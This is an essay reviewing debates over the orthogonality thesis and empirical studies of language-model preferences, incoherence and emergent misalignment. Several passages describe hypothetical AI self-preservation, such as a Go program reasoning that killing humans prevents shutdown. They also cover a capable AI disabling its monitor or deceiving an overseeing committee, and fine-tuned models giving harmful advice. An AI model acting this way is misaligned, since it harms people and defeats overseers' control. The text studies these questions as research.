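Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reach this view by examining the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. (Michael Cannon is not the Lincoln Cannon who proposed the semi-orthogonality hypothesis.) The argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Together they imply that a machine nobody could control might have a goal fatal to us. Müller and Cannon think both claims are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

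In the claim about superintelligence, they take the word to mean general intelligence, which humans have and a superintelligence would have more of. In the orthogonality thesis, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal without reflecting on the goal itself. Their argument then comes to this:

1. A superintelligence could escape human control only if it had general intelligence.
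2. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them.
3. An agent with this ability could not have just any final goal, because reflection would lead it to give some goals up.
4. So the orthogonality thesis is false of general intelligence, though it may be true of instrumental intelligence (from 2 and 3).
5. So no single sense of "intelligence" makes both parts of the standard argument true (from 1 and 4).

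Müller and Cannon do not number these steps, and they never state step 3 this bluntly, but they need it to reach their conclusion.

Müller and Cannon support step 1 with the example of game-playing programs. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it works out that it would win more games if it had more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and no risk of anyone turning it off. To work this out, it has to consider more than the chessboard. Müller and Cannon call this stepping out of a frame, where a frame is whatever an agent treats as relevant to its task. A foot soldier stays in one frame, working out how to carry out an order and survive, while a general has to keep deciding what the problem is and may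 realise that losing a battle would help to win the war.

Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can widen its frame that far would stop before asking whether its goal is a good one. They imagine a vastly improved Go program. Defenders of the standard argument expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

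Müller and Cannon base steps 2 and 3 on what humans do. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and drop it. A defender of orthogonality could say that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, or would not, or would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision. They conclude only that this argument for the danger is unsound, not that AI is safe.

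### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers those four options. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do whatever humans can. He also rules out an agent that revises its goal without acting on the revision, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks a superintelligence would certainly reflect on its instrumental goals, because choosing them well is how it achieves its final goal. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, and says this may depend on its design.

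He thinks it would almost never revise that goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs some standard by which to compare the two goals, and since it has not changed its goal yet, that standard is the number of paperclips. If $U$ is its present utility function, it will switch only if

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{switch}] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep}]$$

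If an agent that wants to make paperclips expects a million paperclips from keeping its goal and a thousand from switching, it keeps its goal. An agent with nearly any other goal would have a similar reason to keep its own.

The same reasoning occasionally favours a switch. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser counts the paperclips and rewrites its goal. (An agent that followed a decision theory designed to resist blackmail might refuse.)

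The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that, by some more fundamental standard, ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if a machine switched goals for this reason, making paperclips was never its final goal. Its final goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim.

He also thinks Müller and Cannon conflate being able to consider a thought with being able to conclude that it is true. The Go program can consider anything a human can, but its intelligence protects it from believing falsehoods, such as that the moon consists of green cheese. Take the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false and the program will reject it. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments,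 the program can see that the thought is true but has no reason to care.

Häggström concludes that the standard argument requires only instrumental intelligence. Everything the paperclip maximiser works out serves its goal, including the calculation that leads it to abandon that goal. He cannot think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He thinks humans change their goals so readily because they are confused about what they ultimately want. He suggests that the nearest human equivalent to the single-minded machine is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin.

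Häggström concedes that the maximiser would give up paperclips, except in the unlikely case that morality requires them, if three conditions hold: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that discovers them must act on them. He admits that if all three hold, his answer to Lindenfors is partly circular, because it assumes that a stable goal of maximising paperclips is possible. He doubts that they all hold, but does not rule it out.

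### Reflecting without revising

The dispute depends mainly on step 3, since Häggström accepts that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals. To refute the orthogonality thesis for general intelligence, Müller and Cannon would have to show that there is a goal $g$ that no generally intelligent agent could have:

$$\exists g \;\; \forall a \;\; \big(\text{General}(a) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{Has}(a, g)\big)$$

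The orthogonality thesis covers "more or less any" goal, so to refute it, proponents of this view would need to identify many goals that generally intelligent agents couldn't keep. Their evidence is that some generally intelligent agents sometimes reflect on a goal and revise it. But other agents might reflect on the same goal and keep it, or be too busy pursuing it to reflect.

In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a discussion of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter noted that humans have pursued very different goals for years, from proving Fermat's last theorem to exterminating whole peoples. Another remarked that the adult at the chessboard might reflect, decide that the child needs to learn how hard the world is, and therefore play to win.

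Müller and Cannon could reply that people who keep terrible goals have not reflected well enough. In the discussion, one of them says only that the results of reflection would not be random, but non-random results could still differ from one agent to another. A commenter imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become far more intelligent without changing sides. Each loyalty came from an accident of history, so better reasoning may have no error to correct.

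Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures an agent moving through the space of possible goals as it revises them. The agent could settle at almost any point if the orthogonality thesis is true, but at only one if Häggström's three moral conditions hold. There could also be a moderate number of points where it could settle. The thesis would then be false of lasting goals, but several very different kinds of superintelligence would still be possible, perhaps including some dangerous ones.

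There is also a principled way to draw the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary. The Go program would lose games if someone turned it off, so this thought changes which plans it prefers. The thought that winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery does not affect its plans, unless people refuse to play against cheats. A program that ranks plans by expected wins therefore has a reason to act on one thought and not on the other, although it can understand both. (The line does not fall exactly where they put it. One of the thoughts they list as inaccessible is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, which a program could find very useful.)

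One participant in the LessWrong discussion offered AIXItl, the computable relative of AIXI, as a counterexample, since it is superintelligent and its goal never changes. Another replied that AIXItl cannot reason about its goals, so it is not evidence about agents that can. The reply is fair, but anyone who gives it accepts that a system could in principle predict and plan superbly, and even forecast what moral philosophers will say next, without ever questioning its own goal.

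### Keeping a goal while learning about the world

An agent that decides never to change its goal might still end up with a different one, because it comes to understand the goal differently. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) uses this possibility to attack what he calls the finality argument. According to that argument, a rational agent never abandons its final goal, because it judges every action by that goal, and abandoning the goal would make it harder to achieve. Totschnig objects that this treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world.

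He takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen. A superintelligence that wants to maximise paperclips has to decide whether an object counts as a paperclip if it can never hold paper, because all the paper and people have been used to make such objects. If it decides that the object doesn't count, it will leave most of the universe alone. Specifying an alloy and a shape instead would not settle the goal's meaning permanently, because technical terms rest on scientific theories, which scientists sometimes abandon. Someone given an old order to collect phlogiston, which chemists once thought burning things released, would have to decide whether to ignore the order or work out what its author would have wanted. De Blanc's translation between an old model of the world and a new one is an attempt to automate such decisions.

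This is a good objection to the finality argument, because an agent that never sees itself as switching goals does not compare switching with keeping its goal. But the objection does not show that there is any goal a general intelligence cannot have. Totschnig says that nobody can predict how a learning machine will come to understand its goal, and he concludes that both the fear of a paperclip AI and the hope of controlling such a machine are unfounded. Unpredictability is a reason to give up only the hope, since an unpredictable goal could turn out to be as odd as making paperclips. Armstrong similarly asks people who think superintelligent machines will fail to keep their designers' intended goals why such failures should produce a narrower range of goals rather than a much wider one.

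Totschnig's other argument does concern which goals a general intelligence could have. Totschnig claims that such an agent would understand that a goal has authority only if some value supports it, and would drop any goal it could not justify. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from the agent's own will, but Totschnig argues that a general AI would change its original goal whichever of these accounts is correct.

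Totschnig assumes that a general intelligence pursues only the goals it considers justified. Most stamp collectors don't believe that some higher value requires them to collect stamps, but they collect them anyway. A paperclip maximiser might likewise agree that nothing justifies making paperclips and keep making them. The assumption also threatens a regress, because if every goal needs a value to support it, we can ask what supports the value. Whatever comes last has no further support, and a defender of the finality argument would call that the final goal. To rule this out, Totschnig would need something like the motivating belief objection, according to which certain beliefs motivate anyone who holds them.

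The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) argues in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that the finality argument has a different weakness, which is that it works only for an agent that can predict the effects of its actions perfectly. No agent can do that, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. An agent with an imperfect model might avoid every action that it believed would change its goal and still change it by accident. An agent short of time or memory may also settle for an action that is good enough, so it could knowingly accept a change of goal.

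Suppose an agent modifies itself 100 times, and each time there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that it damages its goal by mistake. The probability that the goal survives is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{100}$$

which is about 37 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent, and about 99 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 per cent. A better predictor makes fewer mistakes. So among agents that modify themselves, the more capable ones should be better at keeping an arbitrary goal, which is the reverse of what the critics expect.

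It is also hard to say when an agent that revises its goals has changed its final one. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes systems that revise their own goals according to the rule

$$G_{t+1} = f(G_t, S_t, \Delta_t, E_t)$$

Here $G_t$ is the present goal, $S_t$ is the state of the world as the system perceives it, $\Delta_t$ is the mismatch between the goal and that state, and $E_t$ is constraints such as ethical rules and users' preferences. The goal changes, but $f$ may stay the same. Dennis's example is an agent that serves humanity by making paperclips and moves on to something else once there are enough. It drops the goal of making paperclips in order to keep serving humanity. Even a heating controller that lowers its target from 20 degrees to 16 at night revises a goal in this sense, so revising goals is not by itself a sign of general intelligence.

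### A society of limited agents

Armstrong suggests in a footnote that, even if all AIs above a certain level of intelligence must end up with similar motives, a society of AIs below that level could be linked closely enough to form a "superorganism". It would still be highly intelligent, and designers could give it any particular goal. If this is possible, the threshold does little to restrict the goals of highly capable systems, because anyone who wanted such a system with a goal that no single AI above the threshold could have could build it from AIs below the threshold.

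The planner that chooses among random plans shows how this could work. An agent that can compare only two plans achieves an average quality of 2/3. Now take 1,023 such agents, all with the goal of making paperclips, and have them run a knockout tournament between 1,024 plans. Each agent compares two plans and passes on the better one. The winner is the best of the 1,024, so the average quality is now

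$$\frac{1024}{1025} \approx 0.999$$

No member has become any cleverer, but the society as a whole plans far better than any of them.

The society also seems to have the goal of making paperclips. It would end up with paperclips from many different starting points. It stores 1,023 copies of a description of the goal and uses the description in every comparison. If the members learned that steel had run out, they would rank the plans differently, so the goal combines with what they know. The society even passes a version of the test for rats, since it would stop choosing plans for making paperclips if its members stopped wanting paperclips.

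A society can lack a goal of its own even if each member has consistent preferences. Suppose a society has three members. One prefers apples to bananas to cherries, another prefers bananas to cherries to apples, and the third prefers cherries to apples to bananas. By majority vote they prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, so the society has no consistent ranking. This is no problem for Armstrong's argument, because the designers in it can give every member the same goal.

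Some of his other constructions are less convincing as single agents. In one, he pairs a capable AI that wants above all to survive with a monitor that punishes or erases it whenever it fails to promote some goal $G$. The monitor only needs to be intelligent enough to tell whether the AI is achieving $G$. In another, a committee of human-level AIs checks everything a superintelligence does. Both systems promote $G$. But unlike the members of the paperclip society, the most capable part of each system has a reason to rebel, because it does not want $G$. It would stop promoting $G$ if it could disable the monitor or deceive the committee.

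A critic might object that a whole can have motives that none of its parts has. A person may care about justice even though none of their neurons does, and the society might likewise begin to question its goal even though no member could. This is possible in principle, so we cannot infer what a society wants just from what its members want. But in the tournament we can trace every decision. The only messages are plans, each member judges them by the number of paperclips, and no member ever compares paperclips with another goal. A critic would have to show that no society organised this way could be highly capable.

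A tournament may be too simple for running companies or doing science, so the members would need to be fairly intelligent. How intelligent they can be depends on where the threshold lies. If it is below human level, people should already have given up their cruel and pointless goals, but many have not. If it is above human level, the members could be as intelligent as humans, and a large society of them could do whatever human societies do, such as developing vaccines and fighting wars. That society should be capable enough to be dangerous even though none of its members has reached the threshold.

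The argument is much weaker when the members are very limited. Linking a million thermostats would not give them the concept of a court, but linking machines could help with memory. A machine with one kilobyte cannot store the 128-kilobyte list of wanted patterns for the panel of 20 lamps, but 256 such machines could each store half a kilobyte of it. The machine holding the entry for the current pattern would signal whether to stop. The group would have a goal that none of its members could hold, but it would have 256 kilobytes of memory, so this does not show that a one-kilobyte agent could have that goal.

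### Words and facts

Häggström disagrees with Müller and Cannon partly about what to call intelligence. A machine might run companies, make scientific discoveries, outwit governments and predict what moral philosophers will conclude, yet never treat its own goal as something it might give up. Häggström would call this machine superintelligent. Müller and Cannon might say that it lacks general intelligence because it does not reflect on its goal in the right way, even if they agreed with him about everything the machine can do.

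The definition of general intelligence affects which step of the numbered argument is in doubt. If general intelligence requires a readiness to give up unjustified goals, step 3 is true by definition. But then step 1 is doubtful, because the imaginary machine would be very hard to control without having general intelligence. If general intelligence requires only the ability to think about goals, step 1 is more plausible, but step 3 needs an argument. Häggström's remark that all intelligence is instrumental is also partly a matter of definition, since he counts any thinking that serves a goal as instrumental.

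Whether such a machine could exist is a factual question. Müller and Cannon suspect it could not, because they think an agent that can widen its frame far enough to be dangerous can also widen it far enough to question its goal. A contributor to the online discussion *A rejection of the orthogonality thesis* suggests that self-reflection may be a prerequisite for general cognition, but adds that nobody knows whether it is. Another contributor replies that working out how to do something is different from wanting to do it. A cleverer person might see how to fill the universe with tiny squiggles and still have no wish to. This shows that we can understand a goal without adopting it. But the critics' claim is about whether an agent could keep a goal it already has after examining it.

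Armstrong gives a reason to doubt that claim. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Müller and Cannon could answer that a chess computer gets better only at chess, so it never becomes generally intelligent. His point about designers is harder to answer. A designer with an immoral goal who suspected that intelligent machines become moral would use every available trick to prevent it, including programming the machine not to care about morality. The critics have to hold that all such tricks would fail, for every designer and every design. That may be true, but the fact that humans sometimes change their minds is very weak evidence for it.

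The critics also overstate the range of goals a narrow system can have. Totschnig notes that a self-driving car can keep its goal because its model of the world covers only road traffic and never changes. Its makers could have programmed the same car to knock down every stop sign in the area or to burn fuel as fast as possible, but not to pursue a just society, because nothing in its model corresponds to one. Müller and Cannon accept that any level of instrumental intelligence can go with any goal, but by their own account a Go program represents nothing outside its frame, so it can have the goal of winning or losing but not of feeding the hungry.

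## Which goals limited agents turn out to have

The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, so no survey of existing agents could refute it. For example, a car that knocks down stop signs is possible even if nobody builds one. A survey could support the thesis, because a single weak agent with an unusual goal proves that the combination is possible. It could also show whether weak systems usually have stable goals. If they don't, the thesis may be true for limited agents and still be of little use for understanding the weak systems we meet.

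### Competition between goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted online in April 2026, argues that when agents compete and improve themselves in a complicated world, those that value intelligence for its own sake are likely to beat those that value paperclips. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence does not make an agent moral. The idea that competition favours such goals comes from the philosopher Nick Land, who thought that agents under competitive pressure come to want resources and greater intelligence for their own sake. Most people who write about AI treat these as means to other ends.

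Part of the argument is that a paperclip maximiser has two disadvantages compared with an agent that simply wants more intelligence. If it understands the world in terms of particles and fields, it has to keep working out which arrangements of them count as paperclips, just as de Blanc's agent has to translate its goal into each new model of the world. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. The author concedes that a paperclip maximiser would pursue intelligence too, as a means, but doubts that its motives would remain as stable over many rounds of redesign as those of an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake.

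Even a small advantage would matter in the long run. Suppose the two kinds of agent start out in equal numbers, and those that love intelligence multiply 1 per cent faster in each generation. After 1,000 generations they outnumber the others by

$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$$

to one. A census would find hardly any paperclip maximisers, but they would be no less possible than before. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim about possible minds from a much bolder one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. The selection argument, if it works, counts against the bolder claim only.

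Having to work out which arrangements of particles count as paperclips may not refute Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis. An agent that made paperclips for pay would also have to work out which arrangements its customer would accept, so the goal requires this work whether or not the agent wants paperclips for their own sake. Having to turn down tempting changes to itself is a better candidate for refuting the strong form, because an agent working for pay could accept those changes and carry on with the job.

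The author says it would count against the argument if, for example, agents seeking intelligence routinely lost in complex environments to agents with rigid, narrow targets.

### When thinking costs too much

A reader of the essay replied that ants are very successful because they are well tuned to their surroundings. The reader suggested that if very small software agents could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful mechanisms from their competitors, vast numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat the clever ones. The author answered that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That is probably true of ants, but most limited agents are not competing for control of the future either and only have to survive where they are.

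The random planner shows how thinking can cost more than it earns. Suppose a creature considers $n$ plans for finding food, spends one unit of energy on each and carries out the best. If a perfect plan would yield $F$ units, the creature's average net gain is

$$F\,\frac{n}{n+1} - n$$

When food is fairly plentiful and $F$ is 100, considering 9 plans is best and leaves a gain of 81. A creature that considers 99 plans finds more food but uses all of it on thinking. Considering 99 plans is best when $F$ is 10,000, and considering one plan is best when $F$ is only 4.

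A planner that considers only one plan makes no use of its goal. In a poor environment, competition may therefore favour creatures that follow a fixed routine, which is not the same as having a different goal. Real brains don't spend a separate amount of energy on each plan, but they do use energy, and the benefit of using more depends on what there is to gain. The essay is about agents that reflect on themselves and compete in rich environments. It gives no reason to expect simple agents to value intelligence, and its author uses a bacterium seeking sugar as the standard example of a rigid goal.

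### Values that evolved along with knowledge

Francis Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* starts from bacteria and other living things. An organism dies unless it keeps taking in energy and repairing itself. Natural selection has therefore given organisms what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a bad option before it does damage. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry instead of swallowing it and risking poisoning. Even a cell's membrane lets some substances in and keeps others out. Perception evolved to serve the same needs, so Heylighen thinks an animal's eyes pick out dangers and opportunities instead of giving it a neutral picture of the world.

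This explains why limited animals have such similar goals, but it doesn't show that other goals are impossible. Suppose a biologist reversed a bacterium's response to sugar, so that it tumbled less often when the sugar was getting weaker. It would be just as good at swimming away from sugar as its relatives are at swimming towards it. It would starve and leave no descendants, but until then it would be a limited agent with a different goal.

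Heylighen also has an argument that is not about survival. In a world of any complexity, an agent cannot consider everything that might happen next. He estimates that a chess player has about 30 moves to choose from at each of 60 turns, which makes

$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Philosophers and AI researchers call the difficulty of knowing what to ignore the frame problem. In Heylighen's view organisms solve it with their values, which tell them what is relevant. An agent that first built a value-neutral model of the world and then consulted a separate utility function would never finish.

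Limited agents have the least time to spare, so they most need a filter on what they notice. But the filter need not be the one evolution produced. A small machine that collected paperclips could ignore everything except thin pieces of metal. If Heylighen is right, it is hard to replace an agent's goal and leave the rest of it alone, because the agent will have learned to notice the wrong things for the new goal. This difficulty applies to redirecting an existing agent, whereas the orthogonality thesis allows a different agent for each goal.

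Heylighen's remarks about inconsistency are more troubling for the thesis. Vicarious selectors evolved at different times for different purposes, and they often disagree. A hungry person may eat without restraint, then remember an hour later that they wanted to lose weight. Heylighen regards this as a strength, since fear can take over immediately when there is a sudden noise. But it means that an organism has no single utility function, so it may be impossible to place it at one point on Bostrom's graph. A defender of the thesis can reply that an agent may have several final goals. This reply works for an agent that weighs its goals against one another, but less well for one that pursues whichever goal the situation triggers.

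Heylighen thinks the orthogonality thesis also doesn't apply to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because they learn by predicting human writing and so absorb people's values along with their knowledge. If a prompt begins "Killing innocent people is", the likely continuations all condemn it. Researchers can test claims like this by comparing language models of different sizes and by retraining one model in different ways.

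### Preferences in small and large models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They used 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues put each question in both orders and repeated it, which gave them a probability that the model would choose $x$ over $y$. They then looked for the utilities that best explained these probabilities. Each outcome got an average utility and a variance. Let $d$ be the average for $x$ minus the average for $y$, and let $s^2$ be the sum of their two variances. The model should then choose $x$ with probability

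$$\Phi(d/s)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is a half, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in less than 1 per cent of groups of three outcomes. Random answers would be circular in a quarter of groups, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. A single set of utilities also predicted the larger models' choices better, and their preferences between gambles more closely matched the expected utility of the prizes. This is roughly what we would expect from Taylor's argument about consistency.

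The same trend appeared when the models could answer freely. One question was which painting from a Boston museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option they gave the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, and smaller ones did so less often.

The method can miss preferences that small models have. If a model always answers "A", whatever the options, it appears indifferent between all outcomes once its answers are averaged over the two orders. It might have a preference that would show up if it were asked in another way, or it might have none. Being unable to follow a questionnaire doesn't imply a lack of desires, since dogs and babies have desires but can't follow one.

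Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of more capable models were more alike. Taken at face value, this resembles the view that only limited agents can have arbitrary goals. They suggest a less exciting explanation, that large models learn from much the same text. Noise may explain some of it too. Suppose two models have identical utilities, with a variance of 1 across the outcomes, and our estimate for each model adds independent noise with variance $v$. The correlation between the two sets of estimates is

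$$\frac{1}{1+v}$$

which is 0.91 when $v$ is 0.1 and only 0.5 when $v$ is 1. A pair of erratic models would seem to want different things even though they wanted the same. Either way, all 23 models came from developers who were trying to make useful products, and they are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of possible agents.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If larger models have more consistent preferences, we might expect their mistakes to be more consistent as well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking how much of a model's error comes from leaning the same way every time and how much from varying between attempts. They use a standard decomposition from statistics:

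$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that answers 7 every time has an average squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

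Hägele and colleagues gave science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety to several models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent they were, meaning that variance made up a larger share of their error. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about as accurate, so the pattern was not only due to hard questions taking longer.

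Hägele and colleagues studied the effect of size using the Qwen3 family of models, which share a design and go up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error from variance stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. They also report a survey in which one group ranked people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and other groups ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent an entity seemed to the first group, the less coherent it seemed to the others. The survey measured people's impressions, and a clever person's aims may simply be harder to make out.

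Another experiment more directly examines how a goal relates to the skill to pursue it. Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Every network had the same target. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to follow it through a long series of steps.

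After a certain number of steps, the smaller networks could no longer follow the correct path and stopped making progress, which reduced their variance. An observer who saw only where a small network ended up might think it was aiming for the wrong place, when it had only got stuck. Consistent failure in a weak system is therefore poor evidence that it has a different goal.

### How both results can be right

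Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a large one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. Variance makes up 40 per cent of the small model's error and 67 per cent of the large one's, even though the large model is less erratic.

The two groups also measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers about which outcome was better and combined many answers to each question, which reduces variance. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging $E$ of o4-mini's attempts at a question cut the variance to about $1/E$ of its original level. During a long task in the world, an agent usually can't repeat each step many times and average the results, so errors build up from one step to the next.

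An agent could therefore rank outcomes consistently and still fail in a different way each time it tries to bring about the best one. For example, an easily distracted shopper with a fixed list comes home with different wrong items every week. This kind of limitation is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because the agent still has its goals and lacks only the skill to achieve them. The planner that picks between two random plans is limited in the same way.

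Hägele and colleagues conclude more broadly that advanced AI systems will fail inconsistently more often than they will steadily pursue a wrong goal. They sensibly limit this conclusion, because their tasks had well-defined correct answers and they expect consistent errors to dominate where designers have specified the wrong objective in training. Their results also don't show what preferences a model has when no correct answer exists, and Mazeika and colleagues mostly studied such cases.

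### Giving the same model a different disposition

Comparing models of different sizes does not separate ability from values well, because larger models differ from smaller ones in both. A cleaner test is to change only the values of one model. Mazeika and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model by current standards. They simulated a citizens' assembly, using language model outputs and profiles based on US census data, and trained the model to match the assembly's preferences. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

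Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure computer code could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment (described in Rao, Gong and colleagues, *An Emergent Mirage*, 2026). In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect in a simpler setting, with training data such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports.

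Their simplest method froze the original model and trained only a small addition, called a rank-1 adapter. If part of a network is a 5,000 by 5,000 table of numbers, the adapter changes it using 10,000 new numbers instead of 25 million. This small addition could alter its behaviour across many subjects, which suggests that the model's disposition is at least partly separable from its knowledge. That is some evidence against Heylighen's claim that language models do not separate knowledge from values, though he could fairly answer that the original training still supplies most of both.

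Rao and colleagues repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model, and 6,000 questions about money, each with a safe and a risky answer. They trained the model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, and also ran the reverse order. At intervals they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model score the replies. They counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for agreement with human values but above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded nonsense.

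Training on the risky answers made the model misaligned. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign it, and further risky training seemed to have no lasting effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the sudden recovery disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again after realigning it. They also did not find the abrupt internal change that Turner and colleagues had reported at the onset of misalignment. They conclude that the effect is real but brittle, and that earlier work may have overestimated how robust it is.

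*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives more recent figures for models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sport. Each model answered 168 questions on other subjects eight times. Its answers were misaligned 26.8 per cent of the time after the medical training, 34.5 per cent after the financial training and 27.3 per cent after the sports training. The three kinds of training also produced much the same disposition. When tested on 50 pairs of good and bad answers selected from the medical model's output, the financial model had shifted towards the bad answer in all 50 pairs and the sports model in 49.

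### Whether a disposition is a final goal

A model that gives bad advice a third of the time has a harmful tendency, but that tendency need not be a final goal. If each answer independently had a 34.5 per cent chance of being misaligned, the chance of ten misaligned answers in a row would be about one in 42,000. The answers are probably not independent, since a model's earlier replies are part of its input and may make similar replies more likely. Even so, an agent that wanted to do harm for its own sake should do it more consistently than this.

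Rao and colleagues also tested their model on StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model will help with harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but its behaviour hardly changed when users asked for help with something harmful. If its final goal were to harm people, those requests would be its best opportunities. It could be hiding such a goal, but that would make its harmful answers to innocent questions, such as those about household savings, hard to explain.

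Perhaps the training teaches the model to play an unpleasant character. Rao and colleagues describe work by Miles Wang and others, who found features inside models that correspond to misaligned "personas" and showed that activating these features controls the effect. If so, the model could consistently behave like the character without sharing its goals, just as an actor can play a poisoner every evening without wanting to poison anyone.

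The experiments in which rats learned to dislike their food suggest a way to test whether a model wants a user to lose money or only has a habit of giving risky advice. We could convince the model that the user always does the opposite of what it recommends. It would then recommend safe investments if it wanted the user to lose money, but would keep giving risky advice if it only had the habit. We cannot distinguish the two by measuring how often the model answers ordinary questions badly.

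The retrained Llama model agreed with the citizens' assembly on nine questions out of ten, so it had clearly learned a new ranking. But when it could answer freely, it chose its own highest-ranked option only 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent before the training. The model can report which policies are better, but its ranking is at best weakly connected to its decisions, so it is also doubtful that the ranking counts as a goal by the stricter criteria.

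This is only weak evidence against the thesis for limited agents, because the model's developers were not trying to build the most single-minded agent that 8 billion parameters allow, and a different design might follow its ranking far more closely. These models are also large in some respects. At two bytes per parameter, the Llama model takes up 16 gigabytes, about 16 million times as much as the machine with one kilobyte, and it was trained on enough text to have a concept of a court. It is limited in how well it acts, and an agent can be limited in that sense while having almost any goal. The experiments do suggest that weak systems which learn from examples tend to pick up loose tendencies that depend heavily on the situation and on details of the training data, such as the length of the answers. Anyone who wants a weak agent with a definite final goal may have to design the goal into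 it.
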